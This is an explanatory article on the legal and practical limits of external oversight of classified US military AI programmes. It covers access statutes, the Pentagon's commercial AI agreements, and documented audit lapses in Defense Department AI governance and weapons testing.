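# Audit lapses and the limits of external oversight of classified AI development programmes

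## Classified AI programmes and the bodies that oversee them

A classified AI programme is government work on an artificial intelligence system whose details officials may lawfully share only with people who have a security clearance and need them for their jobs. The system might pick out vehicles in drone footage or summarise intelligence reports on a closed network. Usually, a company (the contractor) does most of the engineering under an agreement with a government team (the programme office), which manages the work day to day. Separate officials and legislators have a duty to oversee both. Most of the public record is American, so outsiders can describe only the American arrangements in any detail.

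Secrecy reduces the number of people who can find faults in an AI system. When a company sells a faulty AI product to the public, customers complain, academics test it, journalists report on it and somebody may sue. Nobody without access can do any of this for a classified system. Checking it falls to a handful of official bodies, and a fault outside the subjects they examine has a good chance of going unnoticed.

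### Classification, clearance and need to know

American officials classify information at three levels under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). They mark it Confidential when they can reasonably expect a leak to damage national security, Secret when they expect serious damage, and Top Secret when they expect "exceptionally grave damage". They must also be able to identify or describe the damage. The government must own or control the information, or it must have been produced by or for the government, and it must concern one of eight subjects. These include weapons systems, intelligence methods, and scientific or technological matters related to national security. The last category is broad enough to cover most AI that a defence ministry would buy.

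A contractor's employee who produces something that seems to need classifying usually has no authority to classify it. The employee must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. Officials can also classify a collection of individually unclassified items if together they reveal an additional connection that meets the standard for classification. That rule could apply to much AI work, since a training dataset is a collection of this kind.

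The Obama administration's order on classification bars officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, or to spare anyone embarrassment. It also encourages people who hold classified information to challenge a marking they think is wrong. This check is narrow because the challenger must already have lawful access to the information.

Access to classified information requires more than a clearance, which is an agency's finding that a person is eligible to see information up to a certain level. The IT Law Wiki lists the usual conditions as eligibility, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. A government briefing pamphlet archived by The Black Vault ties that need to the person's official duties. So a Top Secret clearance does not entitle an engineer who works on satellite images to see the files of a submarine project, and the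 same logic applies to an auditor.

Some classified programmes are special access programmes, which have a named access list and stricter limits than their secrecy level alone requires. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) explained, when the Defense Department updated its rules, that the extra measures may include special eligibility reviews, polygraph tests and cover. AcqNotes' *Special Access Program*, a guide for procurement staff, separates acknowledged programmes, whose existence is public but whose details are secret, from unacknowledged ones, whose existence is known only to authorised people. It also sorts the department's programmes by purpose. An AI system still in development would normally belong with the acquisition programmes, which protect research, development, testing and procurement. Intelligence agencies have an equivalent, the controlled access programme, which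 is the subject of the Congressional Research Service's *Controlled Access Programs of the Intelligence Community* and can also be unacknowledged.

### Audit, monitoring, testing and oversight

An audit examines a defined set of records, systems or conduct against a stated standard and ends in a finding. An auditor might compare a contractor's invoices for one quarter with the timesheets and report that the timesheets do not support 40 of the billed hours.

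Monitoring is continuous or nearly continuous. Software might log every query analysts send to a model on a secret network and alert a security officer when an account downloads ten times its usual volume. Testing means running the system under set conditions and measuring its output. For example, a unit might use an image-recognition model on exercise while testers count the lorries it labels as tanks.

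Oversight is the wider duty and authority to find out how a programme is going and act on it. A congressional committee exercises oversight when it reads the test report, questions the programme manager and withholds next year's money. It can do this without testing anything itself, but the quality of its decision is then limited by the quality of the report.

Oversight is external when the body conducting it is independent of both the contractor and the office that runs the programme. A programme office's trial of its own system is therefore not external, however well it is done. Much of the review inside special access programmes is not external either. Under an older Department of Defense rule, three central offices managed these programmes by category and also conducted oversight reviews of them "as required".

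### How AI reaches classified use

One way to obtain an AI system is to have a contractor build it to order. A familiar example is Project Maven, which the Defense Department began in the late 2010s. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) reprints part of the letter in which Google employees asked their company to abandon the project. The employees described a "customized AI surveillance engine" that used imagery from government drones to detect vehicles and other objects and track their motion.

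In the other route, a company adapts a model it has already built for commercial customers to run on a closed network. Anthropic offers models called Claude Gov to national security users. Google offers air-gapped systems (ones with no connection to outside networks) authorised for secret and top secret work, according to TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’*. The two routes can overlap. xAI has promised national security customers custom models and engineers to work alongside them, according to GovCon Wire's *Elon Musk-backed xAI unveiled a suite of frontier AI products*. Claude first reached the department's classified networks inside a Maven toolkit from the software company Palantir, so the name Maven, once used for a bespoke project, came to cover a commercial model as well.

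For an overseer, the two routes differ in how much of the development the government saw. When a contractor builds to order, the programme office writes the requirements and can ask about the data and the design as the work proceeds. When a company adapts a commercial model, it has usually finished most of the training before the agreement begins, for its own purposes and at its own expense, so the government's paperwork covers only the adaptation and the delivery. The Defense Department leans towards the second route. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office described a "commercial-first approach" when it announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 14 July 2025 (CDAO, 2025).

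All four awards are other transaction agreements, a type of American agreement for research or prototypes that is exempt from most ordinary procurement rules, although CDAO called them "contract awards". Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, and Google sales executive Kelly (2025), in *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*, also used the word "contract". The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists each of the three awards made that day as an other transaction agreement. It names the third recipient as AIQ Phase LLC, not xAI, but this must be xAI's vehicle if the two announcements of that date describe the same awards. OpenAI had received its agreement a month earlier, and HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, an entry in a commercial database of federal awards, reproduces an official notice with the same wording.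 Anthropic's own announcement also used the correct term.

Each agreement had a ceiling of $200 million, but the department initially committed only $1,999,998 to each, or 1% of the ceiling. At the end of March 2026, the HigherGov entry for OpenAI still showed about $2 million committed, with the end date extended by a year to June 2027. Classified orders under some other agreement would not necessarily appear there. Albon noted that the department had not specified which missions the work would support.

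The legal type of these agreements leaves cost auditors with less to examine. HigherGov lists OpenAI's agreement as exempt from the cost accounting standards, the government's rules on how contractors measure and assign their costs, and HigherGov's *HQ08832590014*, the entry for Anthropic, shows the same exemption. All four agreements are also for a fixed amount, so the government pays an agreed sum rather than reimbursing expenses.

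The agreements of May 2026 went further into secret work. The Defense Department, using the name Department of War, which it also adopted in 2025, announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to deploy their AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". The department grades its cloud computing environments by "Impact Level". Level 5, the highest grade for sensitive but unclassified data, hosts GenAI.mil, a general platform that 1.3 million of the department's personnel used in its first five months. The eight agreements cover level 6, which handles data up to secret, and level 7, which sources describe differently. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI on its classified networks* (2026) called level 7 "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems", while DefenseScoop's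 *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) took it to cover top secret data. Oracle also advertises cloud environments for special access programmes, according to Edwards's *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (2026).

The department has not disclosed whether these eight deals are contracts or other transaction agreements, and its announcement calls them only "agreements". SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026) called them procurement contracts, but nothing in the announcement supports that. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were already "on contract" and others were still settling details, but people in the trade use "on contract" loosely for either type. The department gave no prices or dates. DefenseScoop could not establish which companies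 were already authorised to operate on the classified networks. OpenAI and Google appear in both rounds, so some of the newer work may run under the 2025 agreements, but that is a guess.

Anthropic was not on the list. It had fallen out with the department over limits on the military use of its models, and the department had labelled it a supply chain risk. That label barred the Pentagon and its contractors from using Anthropic's tools, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (2026). Anthropic sued, and the case was still open that May.

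Much of what these models do on secret networks may be routine. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former Pentagon adviser, told DefenseScoop that much of the department's work consists of printing briefing papers, filling in forms and formatting talking points. She thought the expansion was overdue, but she also wanted users to be trained against automation bias, the tendency to hand too much judgement to a machine. The announcement did not mention any such training.

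### The overseers and their subjects

Seven American bodies, or groups of bodies, do most of the external checking on defence programmes. The first four in the table are parts of the Defense Department, though separate from the programme offices. The inspector general audits and investigates the department from within, and statute guarantees its independence. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the executive branch for Congress.

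| Body | What it examines | What that could mean for an AI programme |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Contract Audit Agency | Costs: contractors' prices, charges and accounting systems | Whether the engineers' hours and computing time billed to the government are allowable |
| Defense Contract Management Agency | Delivery: whether contractors meet the agreed terms, schedule and quality | Whether the software arrived on time and matches its specification |
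| Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency | Clearances of people and security of contractors' facilities | Whether the staff hold the right clearances and the site can protect the model from theft |
| Director, Operational Test and Evaluation | Whether major systems work in realistic conditions | How often a targeting aid is wrong when soldiers use it in a field trial |
| Defense Department inspector general | Fraud, waste, abuse and the management of programmes | Whether an office followed the department's AI policy when it bought a system |
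| GAO | Spending and performance, usually at a committee's request or because a statute requires it | Whether the department can list the AI it is buying and say what it costs |
| Congressional committees (armed services, appropriations, intelligence) | Budgets, laws and the conduct of programmes | Whether to fund the next stage, and on what conditions |

An oversight body responsible for a subject does not necessarily have the right to see everything within it. The Secretary of Defense, for example, can lawfully stop some of the Defense Department inspector general's audits. Some oversight bodies have also had lapses of their own.

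*10 USC 119*, as reproduced by OpenJurist, requires the Secretary of Defense to send Congress's defence committees a separate report on special access programmes by 1 March each year. For each programme in the budget, the report includes a brief description, a brief discussion of the major milestones and the actual cost in every earlier year. A legislator could learn from it that an AI programme is late or over budget, but would have to know to ask what data the contractor had used.

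The table does not mention training, the process in which a developer adjusts a model's internal numbers until it performs as wanted. None of the seven bodies has a general remit that makes examining how a model was trained a routine task. Several could do so in a particular case. GAO or the inspector general could open a review, a committee could demand a briefing, and the test office might trace a failure back to the training data. Some body may also examine training routinely without the public knowing, because an internal or classified instruction could assign the job.

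The nearest thing to a standing examiner of models is a new team for AI model assessment and oversight. Section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year, which became law in December 2025, directs the Secretary of Defense to set up the team and develop a department-wide framework. The framework covers development as well as procurement, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), so it could in principle extend to training. However, its listed contents are standards for performance, testing procedures, security requirements and ethical principles, and an assessor could apply most of those to a finished model without examining training records. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* gives deadlines of June 2026 for the team and June 2027 for the framework. A summary in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*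 (2025), a database entry still awaiting peer review, adds that the team must assess the major systems by 2028 and closes by 2030.

According to the same summary, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer is in charge of the team. That official's office issued the 2025 awards under its own purchasing authority, so for at least those four agreements, the head of the assessors is also the buyer. This makes it hard to call the team external, though it may turn out to be good at its work and will probably have better technical staff than most auditors can hire. Under the act, each intelligence agency must likewise track the safety, lawfulness and trustworthiness of the AI it buys or builds, Lawfare reported, so the agencies keep the records on themselves.

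Speaking about the 2025 awards, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute argued for stricter oversight. She said that independent assessment of companies' claims has always been a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems, and that it guarantees "no aspect of the system's pipeline is compromised". No inspection can guarantee that, but her focus on the pipeline is useful because a model's pipeline begins with its training data, well before a cost auditor or delivery inspector would normally get involved.

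## The legal right to inspect, and who can refuse it

American law often lets an executive branch official refuse an overseer access to a classified programme, usually on condition that someone else is told about the refusal. The four rules that matter most for a secret AI system govern what Congress learns about special access programmes, when the Secretary of Defense can stop an inspector general's audit, how far intelligence agencies must open their files to GAO, and when GAO can read a company's records under an other transaction agreement. None of them lets the overseer overrule a refusal.

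### What Congress learns about special access programmes

The first rule, section 119 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, dates from 1987. Besides the yearly report on costs and milestones, it requires the Secretary to submit a separate report on new special access programmes by 1 February. That report must justify the special access label, estimate the total cost and identify similar existing programmes or technologies. A committee could learn from it, for example, that two offices were each paying for a model to find ships in satellite images. The Secretary must also normally give 14 days' notice before changing a programme's classification or making any part of the programme public.

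The Secretary can leave information out of any of these reports after determining that including it would harm national security. Officials call a programme treated this way a waived programme. The Secretary must decide case by case, and must then give the missing information and the reasons for withholding it to the chairman and senior minority member of each defence committee. Under the statute, these committees are the armed services committee, the appropriations committee and the appropriations subcommittee on defence in each chamber, so at most 12 legislators receive the details. The section does not mention their staff, who are most likely to understand a technical report.

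The 12 can object, ask questions and try to cut the programme's funding, but the section gives them no veto over the waiver. The Secretary must still notify the defence committees and wait 30 days before starting a special access programme, because the waiver clause does not cover that requirement. But the statute doesn't specify what the notice must contain, so the programme's name and a one-sentence description might be enough.

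It is unclear whether the yearly reports are still due. An official note printed with section 119 gives 31 December 2021 as the date the annual reporting duties ended. But a related provision of the U.S. Code, on other departments' special access programmes, excludes the Defense Department because it "is required to submit reports" under section 119. That suggests the reports are still due, unless Congress wrote the provision before the cut-off. The note does not cover the 30-day rule or the duty to report changes of classification. According to a summary of the neighbouring section of the U.S. Code, Congress has also barred the Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence from ending any access to classified programmes that the defence committees had when the defence authorisation act for 2022 became law. The bar extends to programmes that come under the committees' jurisdiction later.

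### When the Secretary can stop an audit

The Defense Department's inspector general normally chooses what to audit. The main exception is in section 408 of title 5 of the U.S. Code. It puts the inspector general under the Secretary's "authority, direction, and control" for any audit, investigation or subpoena that needs access to information about sensitive operational plans, intelligence, counterintelligence, some ongoing criminal investigations, or any other matter whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. Most special access AI programmes would probably fit at least one of these categories.

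For such information, the Secretary can prohibit the inspector general from starting, continuing or finishing an audit, accessing the information, or issuing a subpoena, if the Secretary determines that the prohibition is necessary to preserve national security interests. Losing the subpoena could badly hurt an AI audit, because the inspector general can ordinarily use it to compel a contractor's employees to testify, including the lead engineer who knows the system best, and a federal court can enforce it.

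After a refusal, the inspector general has 30 days to send a statement to the armed services committees and the main oversight committees of both chambers. The Secretary then has another 30 days to send them the reasons, so legislators could wait 60 days for an explanation. The same reporting requirement applies if the Secretary uses the power of direction without stopping the audit, for example by ordering the inspector general to exclude the training data.

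The Secretary's decision cannot be appealed. The committees can hold hearings or change the law, but finding the reasons weak does not restart the audit. The section also does not require anyone to publish the statements, so it is hard for outsiders to know how often a Secretary has used the power.

The notice rule also has a gap. The Secretary's power to prohibit applies after the inspector general has decided to act, so an inspector general who never proposes an audit because they expect a refusal has nothing to report to Congress.

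### GAO and the intelligence agencies

GAO works for Congress, so an executive official cannot order it to drop a review, but can still withhold the files. According to MuckRock, intelligence officials in the 1990s refused GAO access to material on Defense Department programmes because the programmes were funded through the national intelligence budget. The Federation of American Scientists (2011) described a longer pattern in which the executive branch tried to confine intelligence oversight to the congressional intelligence committees.

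Gene Dodaro, then head of GAO, told Congress that this resistance had "greatly impeded GAO's work for the intelligence committees" and put its work for other committees at risk, as McClanahan (2023) recalled in testimony to Senate appropriators. Congress responded in 2010 by telling the Director of National Intelligence to write a directive on GAO's access. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* required the Director to consult the head of GAO, but the agencies' side still wrote the directive. One congressional official called a draft of it "shockingly bad".

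The Director's office (ODNI) issued the final directive, *Comptroller General Access to Intelligence Community Information*, in 2011. It is more favourable to GAO, which the Comptroller General heads, than that history would suggest. Agencies should presume cooperation and must not refuse GAO categorically. They also cannot withhold information solely because the programme draws on the national intelligence budget, which was the old objection.

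However, the head of each agency decides which of that agency's own documents GAO can see. Under the directive, agency heads should generally withhold information within the intelligence committees' purview when GAO is auditing "core national intelligence capabilities and activities". These include collection, counterintelligence, funding, and "intelligence analyses and analytical techniques". Agency heads may not share information on intelligence sources and methods, or on covert action, at all. A model that summarises intercepted messages is arguably an analytical technique, so an agency head could deny GAO access to it on an ordinary reading of the directive.

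Before refusing a GAO request, an agency must look for another way to meet it, and GAO can escalate the dispute to more senior officials in the same agency. An agency that still refuses must give GAO a written justification and send a copy to the Director's legislative affairs office. The directive provides no appeal outside the agency and does not require the agency to tell Congress, though GAO can do so itself.

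The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Should Not “Categorically” Deny GAO Access to Intelligence* quotes the Defense Department's own policy for its intelligence agencies, under which the head of GAO "may be prevented from compelling access" to foreign intelligence and counterintelligence information. Officials are also told to consider each refusal carefully and support it properly. This guidance is useful to cooperative officials but gives GAO little means of challenging a refusal by an uncooperative one.

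### GAO and the contractor's records

GAO can also seek records from the company. Section 4022 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, governs prototype projects under other transaction agreements. If an agreement provides for payments of more than $5 million in total, the section requires a clause that lets the head of GAO examine the records of any party to the agreement and of other firms that take part in the work, such as a subcontractor that labels the training images. GAO decides whether to use the clause. The section does not deal with clearances, so GAO's staff presumably still need a place on the programme's access list.

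The four AI awards of 2025 had ceilings far above the $5 million threshold but initial commitments below it. If they fall under this section, the natural reading is that the ceiling counts, because the agreement "provides for" payments up to that amount. However, an agency could argue that work it has not yet ordered does not count. Congress wrote that the cost includes "all options" where the same section sets levels for senior approval, but not where it sets this threshold.

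There are three ways for GAO to end up with less:

- The requirement does not apply to a company that had no other agreement giving a government body audit access in the previous year.
- If a company's only government agreements in that year were other transactions or cooperative agreements, GAO can examine only the types of record that those agreements had already opened.
- The head of the contracting activity (the office that makes the agreement) can waive the clause in the public interest, but must first send Congress and GAO a notice with the reasons.

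GAO's right also expires three years after the final payment, even if the department is still using the system.

The first two exceptions fit the section's wider aim of favouring companies that have not traditionally worked for the department. A young AI company might well stay away if a first agreement exposed all its records to government auditors. Unfortunately, this means GAO can have the weakest rights over the companies the government knows least. The waiver at least requires notice to Congress before anyone signs. Congress could then object in time, but the section sets no waiting period, so the notice could arrive the day before signing.

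### One contract under all four rules

In a hypothetical case, a Defense Department agency that also belongs to the intelligence community agrees to pay $90 million to a young company that has never worked for the government. The company will build a prototype model that finds disguised missile launchers in satellite images. The work is a special access programme, and the Secretary has waived the ordinary reporting.

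Work begins 30 days after the defence committees receive their notice. The 12 senior legislators receive the fuller account, which covers the cost, the milestones and the reasons for the waiver. A year later, an engineer tells the inspector general that the model had been trained on some of the test images. If so, the company's claim of 94% accuracy is too high.

The inspector general decides to audit the programme. The Secretary forbids it because the auditors would need access to intelligence matters. The inspector general reports this to the committees, and the Secretary sends them the reasons a few weeks later. One dissatisfied committee asks GAO to review the programme. GAO requests the test records from the agency, but the agency head refuses in writing, calling the model an analytical technique. GAO then turns to the company, but the company's agreement has no clause giving GAO access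 to its records, because the company had no government agreement that allowed audits in the year before it signed.

Nobody has broken the law, and no external overseer has compared the test images with the training images. Section 119 does not require test results. The 12 legislators could still threaten the budget, which is probably the best remedy left, but they would first need to hear about the complaint and understand why it matters.

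This case was unlucky, because the Secretary or the agency head could have said yes, and one approval might have been enough to find the problem. But the four chances of getting in under the rules are not independent. The officials who can refuse mostly work in the same department and will often share the same worry about a secret, so one refusal makes the next more likely.

### The security case for narrow access

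Officials who refuse may have a good reason. Each person who learns a secret could sell it, mention it carelessly or lose control of a computer that holds it. If each reader independently had a 0.1% chance of causing a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak among *n* readers that year would be 1 − 0.999ⁿ. This is about 1.2% for 12 readers and 39% for 500. The 0.1% is invented, but the risk grows with the number of readers whatever the true figure is.

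GAO has accepted part of this argument. In *Requests for Intelligence Information*, an older memo that the CIA released in 2022, the head of GAO told staff to take "particular care" when planning, conducting and reporting on intelligence work, to protect sources and methods. Under the 2011 directive, GAO must name the people who will see classified material, confirm their clearances and keep any documents in accredited facilities. GAO employees also face the same legal penalties for improper disclosure as staff of the agency they inspect.

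The same arithmetic weakens the security case against a small audit team. If 100 people already work on a programme, five cleared auditors raise the yearly chance of a leak from about 9.5% to 10.0%. That added risk is real, but it is small compared with the harm of fielding a targeting model that doesn't work. Security is a much stronger argument against sending a full technical report to every member of six committees.

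The formula leaves out one risk that supports the agencies' case. An engineer usually knows one programme, but an auditor may know 20, and a single disloyal auditor could then expose all of them. Using separate audit teams for separate programmes would reduce that risk, though it would make it harder to notice the same fault in two places. The risk also depends on what an auditor takes away. An adversary could use a copy of the model to search for ways to fool it, but would learn much less from a list of test scores. A good reason to keep the model on a secure site therefore does not by itself justify keeping the auditor out.

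### Access is not independence

Overseers need the legal right to see a programme, but they also need enough independence to inspect it and report what they find without losing their jobs. Section 408 gives the inspector general's independence some protection by barring members of the armed forces from the post and by giving the office its own general counsel, whose only client is the inspector general.

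Those protections did not prevent President Trump from dismissing about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including Robert Storch at the Defense Department. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each removal, and he gave neither. Storch and seven others sued. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes of the federal district court in Washington ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate anyone. She reasoned that the President could give the notice and dismiss them again a month later.

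The ruling left the eight out of office, and as a district court decision it does not bind other judges. It treated the notice requirement as a legal duty with a very weak remedy. A copy of the U.S. Code checked in July 2026 lists no amendment to section 408 since 2022, so whoever holds the post has the same access rights and the same power to open audits and compel testimony that Storch had.

An inspector general who fears dismissal may be slower to use those powers, or may avoid an awkward AI programme altogether. If no audit is opened, the Secretary has none to forbid and the committees receive no statement. Dismissals elsewhere in government could have the same effect without anyone giving an order. Such avoidance would be very hard to prove, since an inspector general can have many good reasons for not opening a particular audit.

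GAO's independence from the executive is more secure because it belongs to the legislative branch and the President cannot dismiss its head. But it has a weaker claim to inspect an intelligence agency.

### The double black box

An independent overseer with full access would still have to understand the system. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls the combined problem of access and understanding a "double black box" in her 2025 book and a Just Security piece, both titled *The Double Black Box*. The outer box is the secrecy around national security decisions. Congress has few staff and limited expertise to scrutinise those decisions, and the courts largely defer to the executive. The inner box is the AI system, whose users and even programmers often cannot tell why it reached a particular answer.

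Deeks argues that government secrecy and the opacity of AI models make each other worse. Overseers of secret work already find it hard to learn whether an action was lawful, whether it was wise and who was responsible. If officials acted on a model's recommendation, overseers must also find out how good that recommendation was and who is responsible for the model's errors. This matters even when officials act in good faith, because those working in secret are as prone to sloppiness and groupthink as anyone else and have fewer outsiders to correct them.

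Faiza Patel, who co-directs the Brennan Center's liberty and national security programme, agrees with the book's diagnosis in her Lawfare review, *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025). She notes that others had already linked secrecy with the opacity of AI, and finds the book most valuable on how the two impede oversight in practice. For example, government lawyers will struggle to trace a model's training data, especially when a private contractor trained the model. Legislators may not even know which incidents to investigate.

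Patel mainly criticises the remedies. Deeks would have the executive notify Congress about risky uses of AI, much as it does about covert action. Patel objects that such rules presume separate, identifiable events, whereas a model that supports battlefield command may run continuously. It is unclear which of its outputs Congress should hear about, or whether legislators and their staff could evaluate them. This objection is serious, and it also applies to section 119, because a yearly account of costs and milestones suits the construction of a submarine better than a model that the contractor might retrain every month.

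Patel also doubts that technology companies will restrain the government, as Deeks hopes they might. She cites the book's own warning that companies could be "careless or untruthful about the training data they use". Anthropic's later dispute with the Pentagon is mixed evidence, since the company did insist on limits but received the supply chain label as a result.

Patel thinks the government could disclose more than people commonly assume. After Congress required a declassification review of important opinions from the secret court that supervises foreign intelligence surveillance, the government released redacted versions. The public learned how some long-hidden programmes worked and whether agencies had followed the court's orders. Officials can redact written legal reasoning line by line, but a model's training records would be harder to redact that way, and a reader might learn little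 from what was left.

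## What counts as an audit lapse, and the documented cases

Oversight can fail even when nobody refuses an overseer access. Auditors may arrive after the decision they could have influenced, or spend their time on invoices when the fault is in the training data. Audit lapses come in five kinds:

- The audit is late or never takes place, as when inspectors first visit a year after soldiers began using a model.
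- It covers too few programmes, so most of them run no risk of inspection.
- It examines the wrong subject, such as the contractor's timesheets when the worry is the model's accuracy.
- It has no binding standard, so the auditor can describe what an office did but cannot call it a breach.
- Nobody follows it up, and the fault stays in place.

A lapse can only be judged against a standard, such as a deadline or a list of programmes that ought to be covered. It does not prove that the AI system is faulty, since an unaudited model may work perfectly well. Most of the documented cases concern the Defense Department's general management of AI and of weapons testing. They provide little information about any one classified programme, but some of the same offices are also responsible for classified work.

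### Late or absent reviews

The Defense Department's Responsible AI Working Council held no meetings from late 2024 until August 2025. GAO reported the gap on 14 October 2026, in a review prompted by a Senate report on the 2025 defence authorisation act.

The council dates from a 2021 memo by Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense. MeriTalk reported that she told the department's AI centre to appoint officials of about a colonel's rank to the council and have them coordinate "responsible AI" across the department. In practice, that phrase means six tenets covering matters such as oversight, verification and monitoring.

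Officials blamed the gap on other work, telling GAO that the division in charge of the council had been writing guidance on generative AI and helping with government-wide material on AI risk, according to Military Times (2026). By February 2026, the department had also filled only three of the 10 posts it authorised for the division in 2023. Officials did not expect to fill the others while the division's parent office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, was restructuring. The head of that office used to report directly to the Deputy Secretary, but a memo of August 2025 moved the office under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025).

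Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that more collaboration could have eased problems they had during the gap. This is their own account, and GAO could hardly test what the council would have achieved. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* (2026) gives inconsistent interpretations of the guidance as one example of a problem the council could help resolve.

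The council does not audit anybody, so this was strictly a lapse in coordination. It still affects audits, because offices that interpret the same guidance differently will probably keep different records that an auditor will struggle to compare. The council is meeting again, but it has no charter setting its members' duties or how often they meet. GAO warned that it was "at risk of lapsing again".

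Missed deadlines are easier to prove. In the appropriations act for 2026, Congress gave the Pentagon's operational test office 60 days to report on how a reorganisation had affected its testing. The office still had not sent the report by May 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

In an older and worse case, Congress ordered an outside study of the role that the department's research chief plays on the council that approves military requirements, with a deadline of 31 December 2022. GAO's *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026) found that the department had not completed it by August 2025, 32 months after the deadline. Deadlines like these usually have no automatic penalty, so someone on a committee has to remember them and object when they are missed.

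### Too few programmes

The test office is also the best documented case of thin coverage. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its civilian staff and drop any function that was redundant or not required by law. GAO audited the results between January and June 2026 by comparing staffing records from before and after the order, interviewing officials, and reviewing documents from the research centre that supplies the office with analysts and stores its test data.

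The office's oversight list had between 237 and 266 programmes from 2021 to 2024. It fell to 173 in 2025, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Some of the 92 programmes that left the list had finished testing, and others had merged or ended. For the rest, the office decided that its oversight was no longer necessary. The drop therefore overstates the loss of oversight, though the remaining staff were in a poor position to argue for keeping a programme on the list.

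The size of the staff cut depends on which posts one counts. GAO's table of authorised civilian posts adds up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. Military Times, citing the Secretary's memo, put the starting figure at 126. On either count, the office lost at least about two thirds of its posts before some were restored.

Coverage is thinnest among programmes on the "middle tier of acquisition", a pathway that lets the armed services field new equipment faster by skipping some of the usual steps. In February 2026, the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 such programmes, even though it had received $10.6 million in the 2024 fiscal year to oversee more of them. The pathway falls outside the office's formal mandate, and its staff told GAO that the services could use the pathway to avoid testing that the law would otherwise require. A prototype AI system could plausibly take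 this route.

Coverage limits an office's chance of finding faults, however good its testers are. If an office oversees a randomly chosen share *c* of programmes, and has a probability *d* of finding a fault in a faulty programme it oversees, its chance of finding a fault in any given faulty programme is *c* × *d*. With *c* at 15/110 and *d* at an invented 80%, the chance is about 11%. Perfect testers would raise it only to 14%, while equally fallible testers who oversaw 30 of the 110 programmes would raise it to 22%. The real office presumably picks the larger or riskier programmes, so it should do better than these figures suggest, though it can't pick well if it knows little about the programmes it leaves out.

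Classified programmes also became harder to oversee because the office lost some of its secure workspace, GAO found. A stoppage on its support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months. The reorganisation eliminated the directorate that had handled emerging technologies, although the office set up new units for cyber and space. GAO asked Congress to consider explicitly requiring the office by law to oversee classified programmes, which suggests that the present duty is not clear enough.

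Much of this evidence comes from the office's own staff, who have an interest in describing the cuts as harmful. GAO found a greater risk that faulty weapons would reach troops, but no confirmed case of this happening. Hegseth openly defended the trade in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He has a point, since soldiers who wait five years for a well-tested system are in danger during those years. However, the department can only make this trade sensibly if somebody measures the acquisition risk, and that was largely the test office's job.

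Overseers also cannot inspect a programme they have never heard of. An official in the Pentagon's research and engineering office estimated that the office's data collection captured only about 70% to 80% of the technology projects under way in the military departments. GAO reported the estimate in February 2026, after a 19-month audit that relied on documents, budget data and interviews.

Officials in the research office told GAO that projects were missing partly because the services worry about how the office will use their data and do not seem to have a complete picture of their own portfolios. Some of the office's technology directors fill the gaps through personal contacts, so what they learn depends on whom they know. Regional and functional military commands also increasingly fund their own research, which the services and the research office would not necessarily know about.

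Air Force officials disagreed. They think the research office already receives more data than it has the resources to analyse. If they are right, sending more data will not help, and the office needs analysts or better software. The office has started a pilot that extracts investment data directly from budget submissions.

The 70% to 80% figure is one official's guess about technology projects of every kind. The Washington Times (2026) applied it specifically to AI and three other fields, but GAO did not break the estimate down by field. The figure still matters for AI because the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office is now part of the research office. Suppose the research office sees 75% of projects. Nobody knows whether the projects it does not see are more likely to be faulty than the rest. If they are equally likely to be faulty, the office does not see a quarter of the faulty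 projects. If they are twice as likely, it does not see 40% of them.

### The wrong subject

In 2022, the Defense Department's inspector general published a report on Project Maven, the drone-imagery programme. As its title, *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven*, indicates, the report examined how officials supervised the contracts. This supervision matters because an official who never checks deliveries can waste a great deal of money, but a model can mistake tractors for tanks even when its contract file is in order.

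Whether an audit has the wrong subject depends on what people use it to find out. An evaluation of contract management is not a lapse if readers want to know how officials managed the contracts, but it becomes one if a minister or legislator treats it as reassurance about the model and no other body has examined the model.

The same mistake is easy to make with cost audits. A contractor might bill the government $4 million for a classified image-recognition model, made up of $2.4 million for 12,000 hours of engineering at $200 an hour and $1.6 million for computing. The Defense Contract Audit Agency can compare the hours with timesheets, check the hourly rate, and ask whether some of the computing served the contractor's commercial customers. If it finds no support for 900 of the hours, it might question $180,000 of the bill.

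The auditors could do all this flawlessly and still not learn that the engineers had trained the model on its test images. The engineers did work those hours, so the cost of their labour may well be allowable. The audit also doesn't cover where the training data came from, what the contractor told the government about accuracy, or how the model behaves when the weather changes.

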